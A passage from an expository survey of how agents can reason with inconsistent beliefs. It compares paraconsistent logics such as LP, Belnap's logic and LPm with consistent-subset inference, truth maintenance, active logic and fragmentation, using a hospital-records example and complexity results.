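If we rank the values from false through both to true, a sentence formed with "and" takes the lower of its two parts' values, and one formed with "or" takes the higher. A sentence is *at least true* if its value is true or both. A conclusion follows from some premises if every assignment of values that makes all the premises at least true also makes the conclusion at least true.

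To show that an inference fails, we need one assignment where the premises are at least true and the conclusion is not. Let p be both and q be false. Then p, ¬p, p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ q all have the value both, which refutes three inferences:

- Explosion, from p and ¬p to q.
- Disjunctive syllogism, from p ∨ q and ¬p to q.
- Modus ponens for the *material conditional*, from p and ¬p ∨ q to q. (The material conditional treats "if p then q" as another way of writing ¬p ∨ q.)

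The last two failures affect agents with consistent beliefs too. Suppose an agent believes that the alarm is ringing, and that if the alarm is ringing, there is a fire. In LP it cannot conclude that there is a fire, because LP always allows for the possibility that the alarm is both ringing and not ringing. Thomas says the lost inferences are arguably "a serious obstacle to using LP for much of anything".

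LP keeps every classical tautology. If a compound sentence is at least true, it stays at least true when a basic sentence in it changes from true or false to both. A sentence that is true in every classical assignment is therefore at least true in every LP assignment. One of these tautologies is ¬(p ∧ ¬p), so an agent that believes p and ¬p also accepts that p and ¬p are not both true, without having to give up either belief.

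### Belnap's four values

In 1977 Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for a computer that answers questions using reports from several sources, where the reports may conflict or leave gaps. The logic gives each basic sentence one of four values, depending on which reports the computer has received. A sentence is "true" if some source has affirmed it and none has denied it, and "false" in the reverse case. It is "both" if sources have affirmed and denied it, and "neither" if no source has mentioned it.

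The computer evaluates compound sentences by tracking support for and against them separately. It has support for p ∧ q if it has support for both parts, and support against p ∧ q if it has support against either part. It has support for p ∨ q if it has support for either part, and support against p ∨ q if it has support against both. Removing the value "neither" gives the LP tables. Oddly, if p is both true and false and q is neither, p ∨ q is simply true, because there is support for p but no support against q.

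Suppose a hospital merges the records of two clinics. One clinic recorded that Ana is allergic to penicillin, and the other recorded that she is not. The merged database also lists her as diabetic and includes the rule that if she is diabetic, she needs a low-sugar menu. It contains nothing about smoking. In symbols, the database is {a, ¬a, d, ¬d ∨ m}.

| Does it follow that ... | Classical logic | LP | Belnap's logic |
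|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is allergic? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana is not allergic? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana is diabetic? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana is not diabetic? | Yes | No | No |
| Ana needs a low-sugar menu? | Yes | No | No |
| Ana smokes? | Yes | No | No |
| Ana smokes or does not smoke? | Yes | Yes | No |

Both logics confine the contradiction to the allergy, but neither concludes that Ana needs the menu, even though the clinics agree about her diabetes. In this example, the two logics differ only in the last row, where Belnap's logic allows "Ana smokes" to have the value "neither".

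### Are some contradictions true?

The value "both" describes the hospital's information about Ana's allergy. One of the clinics has made a mistake, and nobody at the hospital thinks that she both is and is not allergic. *Dialetheism* is the much stronger view that some contradictions are true. Priest is its best-known defender, and a standard example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is false". If it is true, it is false, because that is what it states. If it is false, what it states is correct, so it is true. Priest concludes that it is both true and false.

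Most logicians reject some step of this argument, for example by denying that a language can contain its own word for "true", or by saying that the liar sentence is neither true nor false. Dialetheists reply that English does contain such a word, and that "This sentence is not true" leads to a contradiction even if some sentences are neither true nor false. A common objection to dialetheism is that it makes disagreement hard to express, because a dialetheist who says "what you said is false" leaves open that it is also true.

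An agent can use LP without taking a side in this debate. Testa, Coniglio and Ribeiro (2017), in *AGM-Like Paraconsistent Belief Change*, write that the practical question is not "whether contradictory theories exist, but how to deal with them". But whether the agent accepts dialetheism affects what it should do next. If it regards a contradiction as a mistake, it has a reason to look for evidence and repair its beliefs, as the hospital could by testing Ana. If it thinks the liar sentence is both true and false, it has nothing to repair. The same agent could accept the liar contradiction permanently and the one about Ana only until her test results arrive.

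### Assuming as few contradictions as possible

Even a dialetheist can think that true contradictions are rare and reason classically about everything else. Priest's *minimally inconsistent LP*, or LPm, does this by ignoring assignments that contain needless contradictions:

1. Find the assignments in which every premise is at least true.
2. Discard an assignment if another one gives the value both to only some of the same basic sentences and to no others.
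3. A conclusion follows if it is at least true in every assignment that remains.

In Ana's case, every assignment that satisfies the premises must make "Ana is allergic" both true and false, but no other sentence has to be both. LPm therefore keeps only the assignments in which every other sentence is either true or false, but not both. In these, "Ana is diabetic" is only true, so she needs the low-sugar menu. If the premises are consistent, only classical assignments remain, and LPm gives exactly the classical conclusions.

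Salhi (2021) notes in *Inconsistency Measurement for Paraconsistent Inference* that LPm is non-monotonic, so new premises can remove old conclusions. If a third clinic reports that Ana is not diabetic, "Ana is diabetic" has to become both true and false, and LPm no longer concludes that she needs the menu. This seems reasonable, since the agent should not rely on the diagnosis while its sources disagree about it.

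LPm also loses some conclusions that look safe. Suppose the database says that Ana should see a specialist if she is allergic, and also if she is not. She should see one either way, but LPm does not conclude this when "Ana is allergic" has the value *both*, because each rule can then have that value too. *Complexity Results for Paraconsistent Inference Relations* (Coste-Marquis and Marquis, 2002) describes a variant by Philippe Besnard and Torsten Schaub that handles this case. It prefers assignments that make as many stored sentences as possible true and not also false.

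LPm handles the preface paradox much worse than a conflict between two reports about one patient. For the historian's 459 claims and her preface belief all to be at least true, one claim has to be both true and false, and LPm allows it to be any of them. So for any claim c, there is a remaining assignment where c is both, and there the rule "if c then x" can be at least true while x is false. The historian can therefore no longer apply such a rule to any of her claims, although she has credence 0.99 in each. LPm also lets her join the claims together, so she has to accept that her whole book is correct, although her credence in that is only about 0.01.

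Adding a new conditional to LP also recovers modus ponens. In a version that Middelburg describes, "if p then q" is true when p is false, and otherwise has the same value as q. If p and the conditional are both at least true, then so is q. With this conditional, the hospital could conclude that Ana needs the menu. Middelburg reports that the resulting logic is as strong as a paraconsistent propositional logic can be, since adding any further inferences brings back explosion. It still lacks some familiar inferences, though. If the hospital learned that Ana does not need the menu, it could not conclude that she is not diabetic.

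### How much computation paraconsistent inference takes

Tolerating contradictions might spare an agent the hard computations that repairing them requires. Coste-Marquis and Marquis examined whether it does for a range of three-valued and four-valued logics, building on earlier results by Hector Levesque and by Marco Cadoli and Marco Schaerf. They paid special attention to databases in *conjunctive normal form* (CNF), which are lists of *clauses* that each join basic sentences or their negations with "or". Ana's database is in this form.

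| Logic | Any database and any question | CNF database, and a question about one basic sentence |
|---|---|---|
| LP and Belnap's logic | coNP-complete | Polynomial time |
| LPm, two similar refinements of Belnap's logic, and Besnard and Schaub's variant | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

LP is fast on CNF databases because the agent can only look up basic sentences that are already there as separate entries, not derive new ones. To test whether a basic sentence q follows, the agent can make q false and every other basic sentence both true and false. If every clause is still at least true, q doesn't follow. Any clause that mentions another basic sentence or contains ¬q passes this test, so the only clause that can fail is q on its own. Alan Frisch's 1987 paper on a logic with the same consequences as LP is aptly titled *Inference without chaining*.

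LPm does chain rules together, but deciding what follows from the agent's beliefs is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even when the agent asks about a single basic sentence. According to Coste-Marquis and Marquis, this is hard because there can be exponentially many assignments with no needless contradictions, and because checking whether a given assignment is one of them is also hard. Nebel's example of the m employees shows the first problem. For each employee, LPm can treat either the Monday belief or the Tuesday belief as both true and false, which gives 2ᵐ assignments, the same as the number of possible repairs.

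LPm resembles repair because it is equivalent to a method that looks for largest consistent sets, as Coste-Marquis and Marquis prove. The method replaces each basic sentence and its negation with two independent sentences. "Ana is allergic" becomes "there is a report that Ana is allergic", and "Ana is not allergic" becomes "there is a report that Ana is not allergic". Both new sentences can be true, so the database can no longer be inconsistent. The method then restores the rule that exactly one of each pair is true, for as many basic sentences as it can without causing a contradiction. In Ana's case, it can restore the rule for every basic sentence except the one about her allergy.

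So an agent that adopts LPm to avoid repairing its beliefs faces problems in the same complexity class as revision that considers all the largest consistent subsets. Cut revision, which needs only about log n calls to an NP solver, probably takes less computation than LPm. Adding a new conditional does not solve the problem either. If the language has a sentence that is always false, the agent can write "if p and ¬p, then [that sentence]", which stops p from being both true and false. Doing this for every basic sentence turns LP back into classical logic. Coste-Marquis and Marquis show that questions about a single basic sentence are then coNP-complete.

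Coste-Marquis and Marquis, in *A Unit Resolution-Based Approach to Tractable and Paraconsistent Reasoning*, point out that no paraconsistent logic that agrees with classical logic on consistent premises can always be fast unless P = NP. To see why, take any list of clauses and add "or q" to each one, where q is a new basic sentence. The new list is consistent, since making q true satisfies every clause, and it classically entails q exactly when the original list was inconsistent. A fast logic that agreed with classical logic on consistent premises would therefore give a fast test for consistency.

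The same paper proposes a method that runs in linear time but gives up this agreement. It combines two clauses only when one of them is a single basic sentence or its negation, which is enough to conclude that Ana needs the menu. The proof must also use the question, so the conflict about the allergy does not prove that she smokes. The method still allows each step of explosion separately. From a and ¬a it derives a ∨ s, and from a ∨ s and ¬a it derives s, but it does not derive s from a and ¬a. An agent that stored a ∨ s in its database could then derive s, and anything else in the same way, so the method is safe only if the agent keeps its conclusions separate from its premises.

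Paraconsistent logic has advantages over repair that these complexity classes don't measure. An LPm agent never has to decide which belief to give up, so it doesn't need to rank its beliefs. It can also handle a contradiction inside a single sentence. Suppose a clinic sends one record that says "Ana is allergic and not allergic, and she is diabetic". The only consistent subset of that record is the empty one, so an agent that relies on consistent subsets loses the diabetes diagnosis, while LP keeps it. Coste-Marquis and Marquis offer two readings of their results. On the pessimistic one, every logic they studied is either very cautious or highly intractable. On the more optimistic one, an agent can use a richer language without extra computation. The pessimistic reading seems right for an agent that wants to save computation.

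### Belief revision on a paraconsistent logic

Without explosion there are many inconsistent belief sets, because an agent can believe everything that follows in LP from p and ¬p without believing r. The botanist and the banker who have each contradicted themselves no longer have identical beliefs. Restall and Slaney (1995) report in *Realistic Belief Revision* that the main theorems connecting the AGM postulates to methods of revision still hold on a paraconsistent logic. They add that an agent can remove its inconsistencies gradually, whereas classical AGM removes them all in one step.

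*On Paraconsistent Belief Revision in LP* (Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2022) gives a case where gradual change is clearly better. Suppose the hospital has conflicting reports about Ana's allergy and believes that she is diabetic, then learns that she is not. Classical revision would also settle whether she has the allergy, even though the new information is unrelated to it. The hospital should change its belief about diabetes and leave the conflict about the allergy unresolved.

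But if we simply reinterpret the AGM postulates in LP, they no longer require the agent to give up any beliefs. Every LP sentence is at least true when all the basic sentences are both true and false, so nothing counts as inconsistent. The Consistency postulate is therefore always satisfied, and Vacuity, which requires the agent simply to add new information that doesn't conflict with its beliefs, applies to all new information.

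Weakening Vacuity does not help much. Suppose we require only that revising by a logical truth t changes nothing. In LP, Superexpansion and Subexpansion together imply that revising by "t and p" is the same as revising by t and then adding p. Revising by t changes nothing, and "t and p" is equivalent to p, so revising by p still amounts to adding p.

Priest and Koji Tanaka suggested that on a paraconsistent logic, revision could simply be addition. An agent that revised this way would never give up a belief. If it believed that a bridge was open and then heard that the bridge had collapsed, it would go on believing both. Girard and Tanaka (2016), in *Paraconsistent dynamics*, treat it as an open question whether revision can differ from addition on such a logic, and they define revision operations for it. Testa and colleagues gave another answer a year later.

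The logics that Testa and colleagues use have two negations. The ordinary one, ¬p, can be true together with p, while the strong one, ∼p, causes explosion when combined with p. To revise by p, an agent can remove either negation before adding p. Removing ¬p leaves the agent without a contradiction about p. Removing only ∼p is enough to prevent explosion, but the agent may still believe ¬p alongside p. Their consistency postulate for the first method requires only that the agent not believe ¬p after accepting p, unless ¬p is a logical truth, so it allows contradictions about other things.

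These logics also allow external revision of belief sets, not only of belief bases, which means adding p before removing ¬p. The agent can then consider both sides before it decides. In one of Testa and colleagues' examples, someone who believes in Poseidon provisionally accepts a friend's claim that Poseidon doesn't exist, to think about it better.

More recent work brings other parts of AGM to these logics. Coniglio, Figallo and Testa (2024) add entrenchment rankings in *A Logic for Paraconsistent Belief Revision based on Epistemic Entrenchment*. The algebraic study *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* constructs a revision operation for LP that satisfies generalised versions of the AGM postulates.

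### What makes the agent give anything up

In classical AGM, the agent gives up beliefs because it would otherwise believe everything. A paraconsistent logic prevents this, so an agent that uses one needs another reason to drop a belief. Testa (2015), in *The Cost of Consistency*, argues that consistency conflicts with the aim of losing as little information as possible. The designer of a paraconsistent agent has to decide how much weight to give each.

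Schwind and colleagues turn this weight into a number. The agent compares possible new states with its old beliefs, and reversing its view of one basic sentence costs 1. Making a basic sentence contradictory that was not contradictory before costs c. The agent chooses the states with the lowest total. In their example, adapted here, the agent considers twelve basic sentences false, and then receives news that leaves four main options:

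| Option | Sentences reversed | Sentences made contradictory | Total if c = ½ | Total if c = 1 | Total if c = 2 | Total if c = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 2½ | 5 | 10 | 65 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 53 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 29 |
| D | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

When c is below 1, a contradiction always counts for less than a reversed belief, so the agent never gives up a belief. It can do as well as option A by modifying B or C so that the sentences they reverse become contradictory instead. When c is greater than the number of basic sentences, the agent avoids every new contradiction it can, and here it chooses D. For values of c in between, it accepts a few contradictions when avoiding them would mean reversing many beliefs. With c = 2, for instance, options C and D are equally good.

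If c is at least 1, the method satisfies a local version of the Consistency postulate, in which basic sentences that are free of contradiction in both the old beliefs and the news stay that way. Being "free of contradiction" is stricter than being consistent, and it depends on how the agent expresses its beliefs. Suppose one agent believes "Ana is diabetic and needs the menu", and another believes "Ana is diabetic, and if she is diabetic she needs the menu". These are equivalent in classical logic. When both agents learn that Ana does not need the menu, the first can reverse its belief about the menu. The second ends up with a contradiction about her diabetes, because its beliefs already allowed that she both is and is not diabetic. Consistent beliefs and consistent news can therefore lead to an inconsistent result, however large c is. A large c guarantees a consistent result only if the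 old beliefs are free of contradiction in the strict sense.

In Priest's 2001 theory, an agent ranks possible new sets of beliefs by several criteria instead of one number. Consistency can be one criterion, alongside others such as simplicity. This resembles how scientists choose between theories, but Priest's theory leaves open how much each criterion should count.

Edwin Mares proposed a third approach, which Testa and colleagues summarise. Mares's agent keeps one list of sentences it accepts and another of sentences it rejects, and revises them so that no sentence is on both, though it may accept both p and ¬p. The separate list of rejected sentences is useful because accepting ¬p no longer excludes accepting p. Suppose an engineer wants an agent to stop using a bridge once it hears that the bridge has collapsed. It is not enough for the agent to accept "the bridge is not open". It must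 also reject "the bridge is open", and its logic alone does not determine when it should do so.

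## Limiting inference instead of changing the logic

LP prevents explosion by giving up a rule of inference everywhere, even on subjects where the agent's beliefs are consistent. An agent can instead keep every rule of classical logic and apply the rules to only some of its beliefs at a time. If the premises it combines are consistent, explosion doesn't occur. But the agent then misses sound conclusions that depend on beliefs it did not combine.

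### Reasoning from consistent subsets

In 1970 Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed a way to draw conclusions from inconsistent premises without removing any of them. The agent works out what follows classically from each of the largest consistent subsets of its premises. A *sceptical* agent accepts only the conclusions that follow from all of these subsets, while a *credulous* agent accepts any that follow from at least one.

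The hospital's database about Ana has two largest consistent subsets, each of which leaves out one of the reports about her allergy. Both include her diabetes and the menu rule, so either kind of agent concludes that she needs the low-sugar menu, a conclusion LP does not allow. The sceptical agent draws no conclusion about the allergy. The credulous agent concludes that Ana is allergic and also that she is not, but it never combines the two claims, because no consistent subset entails both. It can still find support both for giving her penicillin and for withholding it.

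Batens (2003), in *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations*, discusses three further versions. The first uses only the sentences that all the subsets share, and the second considers only the subsets with the most sentences. The third accepts a conclusion from a single subset if no other subset supports its negation. The first two always give consistent conclusions, as sceptical inference does. The third never gives both a sentence and its negation, though larger groups of its conclusions might conflict.

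Sceptical inference can lead to surprisingly strong conclusions. For the historian with 459 claims, one largest consistent subset contains all the claims, and each of the others leaves out a single claim and implies that it is false. No subset allows two errors, so a sceptical historian concludes that her book contains at most one, even though her credence in that is only about 0.06. The method assumes that the smallest repair is the correct one, which is a poor assumption when errors are common.

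Raymond Jennings and Peter Schotch took a different approach, which Makaś (2017) describes in *A Certain Version of Preservationism*. They measure how inconsistent a set of premises is by the smallest number of consistent parts into which it can be divided. Ana's database needs two. A conclusion follows if every way of dividing the premises into that many consistent parts includes at least one part that entails it. The agent keeps all its original sentences, including both allergy reports. But it can no longer infer the menu, because one possible division puts the sentence about diabetes in one part and the rule about the menu in the other.

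These methods overlap with paraconsistent logic. Sceptical and credulous inference both lack explosion, so they count as paraconsistent under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*. Batens's *Towards the Unification of Inconsistency Handling Mechanisms* also shows how to obtain all five versions from a single paraconsistent logic by adding rules about which contradictions to assume. Nor do these methods make the computation easier. Sceptical inference is the Π₂ᵖ-complete problem described earlier, and an agent that never repairs its base has to solve it again for every question.

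### Recording the assumptions behind each belief

A *truth maintenance system* is a program that records what each belief depends on. Jon Doyle described an early one in 1979. Systems like his maintain one consistent set of beliefs and have to backtrack when they find a contradiction. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version, from 1986, explores many sets of assumptions at once. *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems* (Provan, 1988) explains how it works.

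Each belief has a *label*, which lists the smallest sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. Suppose the hospital makes three assumptions: the first clinic's records are correct (A), the second clinic's records are correct (B), and the menu rule is up to date (M). Suppose Ana qualifies for a drug trial if she has both the allergy, which only the first clinic reports, and a certain blood type, which only the second clinic reports.

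| Belief | Label at first | Label after the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is allergic | {A} | {A} |
| Ana is not allergic | {B} | {B} |
| Ana is diabetic | {A}, {B} | {A}, {B} |
| Ana needs the menu | {A, M}, {B, M} | {A, M}, {B, M} |
| Ana qualifies for the trial | {A, B} | None |

When the hospital's reasoning program derives a contradiction from A and B, the system records {A, B} as a *nogood*. It then deletes from every label any set that contains both assumptions. This also blocks explosion, because anything derived from the two allergy reports together depends on both A and B. The program can still reason under either assumption, and the hospital can see from the nogood what to investigate.

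In this example the system discards too much, because the second clinic could be wrong about the allergy but right about the blood type. The hospital could make a separate assumption for each record, but more assumptions make the labels longer. Provan shows that for almost all inputs, the time to generate the labels grows exponentially with the number of assumptions. This is true even for Horn clauses, whose consistency a program can check in linear time. Finding the best overall explanations from the labels is NP-hard. Provan concludes that even moderately large problems are infeasible unless someone restructures them first.

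Dependency records take much less computation for an agent that reasons only by applying "if ... then" rules to its stored facts. Alechina, Jago and Logan show in *Resource-bounded belief revision and contraction* that such an agent can give up a belief in linear time and still satisfy all but one of the AGM postulates for contraction.

### Dividing beliefs by subject matter

Rohit Parikh proposed in 1999 that beliefs concern separate topics when they share no vocabulary, and that new information about one topic should not change beliefs about the others. Ana's database splits into a part about her allergy and a part about her diabetes and the menu. The contradiction is only in the first part, so the hospital can use classical logic in the second.

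Real topics overlap, so *An Inconsistency Tolerant Model for Belief Representation and Belief Revision* (Chopra and Parikh, 1999) lets the parts share some vocabulary. The agent answers questions with Belnap's four values. The thesis *Belief Structures and Sequences* (2000) develops the model and describes it as tolerating some inconsistency while keeping classical logic.

Suppose a hospital kitchen's file lists Ana as diabetic and needing the low-sugar menu. The pharmacy's file lists her as not diabetic, and under its rules, patients without diabetes can have a sugary cough syrup. Each file is consistent on its own, but someone who checks both to see whether Ana is diabetic will find both yes and no. If the kitchen checks only its own file about the menu, and the pharmacy checks only its own about the syrup, each can get a yes, and Ana gets a low-sugar dinner and a sugary medicine.

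Vocabulary is also an imperfect guide to topics. Parsia's dissertation on topicality in belief revision describes a hypothetical conference panel with three papers about Kant. All three are on topic, but none need affect whether a sentence in another is true. A single sentence, such as "patients with allergies eat on ward 3", can also join two previously separate topics.

An agent can also leave its beliefs undivided until someone asks a question. *Relevance Sensitive Non-Monotonic Inference on Belief Sequences* (Chopra, Georgatos and Parikh, 2000) represents beliefs as a list of sentences in the order the agent received them. To answer a question, the agent builds a consistent set from the list, preferring relevant sentences and, among those, more recent ones.

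### Checking only the beliefs near the news

*Resource Bounded Belief Revision* (Wassermann, 1998) generalises AGM to agents that are not ideal reasoners. Wassermann and Sven Ove Hansson developed *local change*, in which the agent restores consistency only among the beliefs relevant to what it has just learned.

Wassermann's *Local Diagnosis* (2000) applies this to a faulty circuit with 11 components. The agent's base has 33 sentences: two describing how each component behaves, and one for each component saying that it works. The agent sees that wire C and wire F are both off. If everything worked, component Y would turn wire E on whenever C was off, and component Z would then turn F on. To find the fault, the agent takes these steps:

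1. It marks the wires mentioned in the observation, C and F.
2. It follows the links from each marked item to the items that depend on it, and marks those too.
3. It stops when it reaches the end of every path, or when it runs out of time or memory.
4. It collects the sentences that mention the components it has marked, and looks for a repair among them.

The search reaches Y, Z and one irrelevant component. This leaves nine of the 33 sentences to check, and they show that either Y or Z is broken. If the agent has to stop early, it still has the sentences closest to the observation. Wassermann notes that Fiat's repair centres used a diagnostic system based on similar dependency graphs.

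The agent depends on having the right links between its beliefs. An engineer can read such links off a circuit diagram, but no such diagram exists for everything a person believes. In Cherniak's example, Smith failed to connect lighting a match to see with starting a fire, and a local search over Smith's memory would have missed the danger because that link was missing. Contradictions among beliefs that aren't closely linked to any new information can also remain in the belief base indefinitely.

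### Reasoning in time steps

A truth maintenance system and a local search both decide which beliefs to use together. *Active logic*, developed by Perlis and colleagues, instead controls when the agent can use its beliefs. *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world* (Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues, 2008) gives a formal account of active logic and reports practical success with a reasoning program based on it.

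Reasoning takes place in numbered steps. At each step the agent applies its rules once to its current beliefs, and what it derives becomes available at the next step. Most beliefs carry over from one step to the next. But if a sentence and its negation are both current, the agent records the contradiction and carries neither of them forward. This interrupts the four-line derivation of explosion:

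| Step | Current beliefs |
|---|---|
| 1 | p, ¬p |
| 2 | p ∨ q, and a record that p and ¬p conflicted at step 1 |
| 3 | p ∨ q, and the record |

To derive q, the agent needs p ∨ q and ¬p at the same step, but by the time it has p ∨ q, it no longer has ¬p. *On the reasoning of real-world agents* states that every classically sound rule remains sound when the premises are consistent.

The agent does not always notice a contradiction in time to avoid deriving an arbitrary conclusion from it. Suppose it believes p, derives p ∨ q, and then derives ¬p from other beliefs. All three sentences are now current, so the agent derives q in the same step as it notices the contradiction. An agent that rarely adds arbitrary alternatives such as "or q" to its beliefs will seldom have this problem.

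One of Perlis's everyday examples shows how an agent might resolve a contradiction. A man thinks he sees his wife drive past in her car, but he also believes the car is at the garage for repairs. He stops relying on either belief and keeps looking until he sees that the number plate is not hers. He then returns to his old belief, whereas AGM would have required him to accept the new one. Perlis calls this preference for the latest information "recency-prejudice" and thinks it conflicts with how people reason.

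Suspending the two contradictory sentences may not be enough, because the beliefs that led to them can remain. If the man still believes that the car he saw was his wife's, he can again derive at the next step that her car is not at the garage. He has to trace the conflict back to the mistaken identification, and a truth maintenance system's dependency records would help.

### Limiting the depth of reasoning

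An agent can also limit the effort it puts into each question. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, measure effort by how deeply the agent nests reasoning by cases, as did earlier work by Marcello D'Agostino, Marcelo Finger and Dov Gabbay. At level 0, the agent draws only conclusions that don't require reasoning by cases. At level 1, it can suppose that some basic sentence is true, then suppose that it is false, and accept whatever follows from both suppositions. At level k, it can nest these suppositions k deep.

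If the agent has no reports about Ana's allergy, at level 0 it does not conclude that she should see a specialist, even though the two rules together require it whether or not she is allergic. At level 1 it reaches that conclusion by considering both cases.

For any fixed level, the agent can answer in polynomial time if each sentence in its base is a list of alternatives joined by "or", with each alternative made up of basic sentences or their negations joined by "and". Converting a long sentence to this form can take exponential time, but Klassen and colleagues expect most stored facts to be short. The running time still grows quickly with the level. With 1,000 basic sentences, a simple search checks about 2,000 suppositions at level 1, 4 million at level 2 and 8 billion at level 3.

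The limit keeps hidden contradictions from doing harm. In the school timetable with five classes and four rooms, two nested suppositions are never enough to reveal the conflict, so an agent at level 2 can use the timetable without deriving arbitrary conclusions from it. But if the agent believes both p and ¬p, it believes every sentence even at level 0, and Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that with enough effort their agent can derive anything from contradictory beliefs. Active logic isolates contradictions once the agent has noticed them, so an agent could use both methods.

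### Fragmentation

Philosophers have proposed that people's beliefs are divided in a similar way. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis says he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the street and the railway would meet at an angle of at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees, so they could not be roughly parallel.

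Lewis thought that his beliefs were in overlapping fragments, each of them consistent, and that different fragments guided him in different situations:

| Fragment | Beliefs | What also follows |
|---|---|---|
| Street | Nassau Street runs east–west, and the railway is parallel to it. | The railway runs within 40 degrees of east–west. |
| Railway | The railway runs north–south, and Nassau Street is parallel to it. | Nassau Street runs within 40 degrees of north–south. |

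Neither fragment contained all three beliefs, so neither implied a contradiction. When Lewis noticed the conflict, he concluded that both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast–southwest. He kept only the belief that they were parallel and replaced the other two with a compromise. Each largest consistent subset of his three beliefs keeps two of them, so none would have given him that answer.

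Robert Stalnaker had a further reason to adopt fragmentation. He represented a state of belief as the set of possible situations it leaves open. On this view, a person believes everything that follows from their beliefs, and inconsistent beliefs leave no situation open. Someone with inconsistent beliefs must therefore have more than one state of belief. Andy Egan argued that fragmentation can be useful because it limits how far a mistake in perception spreads.

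Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo connect fragments to memory. In one of their examples, which Johnston describes, Jack can answer "Who is Beatrice Ogden?" by saying that she lives in apartment 2h, but he can't answer when asked who lives in apartment 2h. They hold that what a person believes has to be stated relative to a way of prompting that person, and that two beliefs are in the same fragment if the same prompt gives access to both.

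### Objections to fragmentation

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that fragments do not correspond to anything psychologists have found. The brain seems to have separate memory systems for animals and for tools, but a picture of an octopus can remind someone of facts about octopuses without reminding them of facts about spiders. If the person's beliefs about octopuses and spiders conflict, those beliefs have to be in different fragments even though they are in the same memory system. Elga and Rayo can reply that a fragment is whatever a given prompt makes available, so it need not match any part of the brain. There may then be as many fragments as prompts.

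Johnston suggests a coarser division, into groups of beliefs that belong to different ways of reasoning, such as finding one's way around or judging whom to trust. This explains why some conflicts are hard to avoid, since different ways of reasoning can give different answers to the same question. It does not cover every case, because someone could easily have conflicting mental maps for travelling by train and on foot, and Johnston doubts that these count as different ways of reasoning.

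Norby also objects that the theory does not predict which fragment will guide a person on a given occasion. According to the theory, people act on a belief when its fragment is active. But if "active" just means that the fragment is guiding what they do, this amounts to the claim that people act on a belief when they are acting on it. The claim that people act on each of their beliefs in *some* circumstances is too weak, because people also sometimes act on things they merely go along with. If a friend says that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat, you might talk as if the tooth were gold even though you know it isn't.

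A defender of fragmentation could use research on memory to say when each fragment becomes active. Norby answers that this research would then explain the behaviour without fragments. Norby seems right that a theory of fragmentation explains little until it includes a rule for activation. But Wassermann's search is such a rule, since it determines which beliefs an observation brings up and in what order. Even if we don't call those beliefs a fragment, the agent still has inconsistent beliefs that guide it at different times.

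A third problem is explaining why an agent should ever merge its fragments. Each fragment is consistent, so the agent can't detect a problem by examining one alone. The main reason to merge them is that the agent can't answer some questions using only one. Lewis could use one fragment to walk along Nassau Street and the other to take the train, but he would have to combine them to draw a map of Princeton. An agent that never faces such a question has less reason to merge its fragments, although a later section examines whether its choices could still conflict.

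Johnston thinks people sometimes need two conflicting fragments at once and should not merge them. For example, the smoker who has resolved for the fourth time to quit might have to decide whether to bet a friend a large sum that he will not smoke for a year. If he relies only on his record or only on his resolution, he ignores part of his evidence. Merging the fragments would force him to drop one belief, and perhaps much of the reasoning behind it. Johnston concludes that he should keep both beliefs and weigh them against each other. But he could weigh his record against his resolution without believing both that he will smoke and that he won't, so the example supports using both sources of evidence more clearly than it supports keeping both beliefs.

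### Beliefs as answers to questions

Hoek (2024), in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, objects that fragmentation allows too much inconsistency. If Joe believes the party is on Wednesday, we expect him not to believe that it isn't, but a fragmented Joe could believe both, in different fragments. Hoek finds it arbitrary to rule this out by requiring that any two fragments be consistent, since one could equally require this of any four or five. It is also unclear how fragments could stay consistent with one another if they are really separate.

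Hoek proposes that each belief is an answer to a particular question. A question divides the possible situations into groups, one for each complete answer. "What month is it?" is *part* of "What is the date?", because anyone who fully answers the second has also answered the first. Hoek requires that a person's beliefs about a question match their beliefs about each of its parts, and that they not believe anything that rules out every situation.

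So beliefs about overlapping questions have to agree where the questions overlap. Nobody who meets the requirements can believe both that Jill and Jack are over 21 and that Jane and Jill are under 18, because these beliefs disagree about Jill's age. Hoek calls this a *blatant* inconsistency. Other inconsistencies are *opaque*, and a minimally rational person can have them. For example, they can believe that Ann is taller than Bo, that Bo is taller than Cy and that Cy is taller than Ann. Any two of these beliefs answer questions that overlap on one person's height, but they do not disagree about that height, so the conflict stays hidden.

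Whether the inconsistency in Lewis's beliefs is blatant or opaque depends on which question the third belief answers. Suppose he believed that the street and the railway were parallel as a partial answer to "Which way does each of them run?" That question includes the direction of each, so he would have had to combine all three beliefs, and the inconsistency would be blatant. If he had considered only "Are they parallel?", the three questions would not overlap and the inconsistency would be opaque. On Hoek's account, then, Lewis could have had these beliefs only as long as he did not ask which way both of them ran. This account is more specific than fragmentation about what leads an agent to notice a conflict, but it does not predict when someone will ask the question.

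### Comparison with paraconsistent logic

| Approach | Inferences it loses | Running cost | How the agent notices a contradiction | What drives repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | Disjunctive syllogism, even on consistent subjects | coNP-complete, but polynomial for simple questions to databases in CNF | It finds that it accepts both p and ¬p. | Nothing in the logic, so the designer must add a reason |
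| Sceptical use of consistent subsets | Anything that some largest consistent subset does not entail | Π₂ᵖ-complete for each question | It checks consistency to find the subsets. | Nothing, since the method works without repair |
| Assumption-based truth maintenance | Anything that depends on assumptions known to conflict | Labels that can grow exponentially | Its reasoning program derives a contradiction. | Nogoods, which show which assumptions to test |
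| Division by subject matter | Conclusions that combine separate parts | Reasoning within small parts | Two parts give different answers to one question. | News or questions about that subject |
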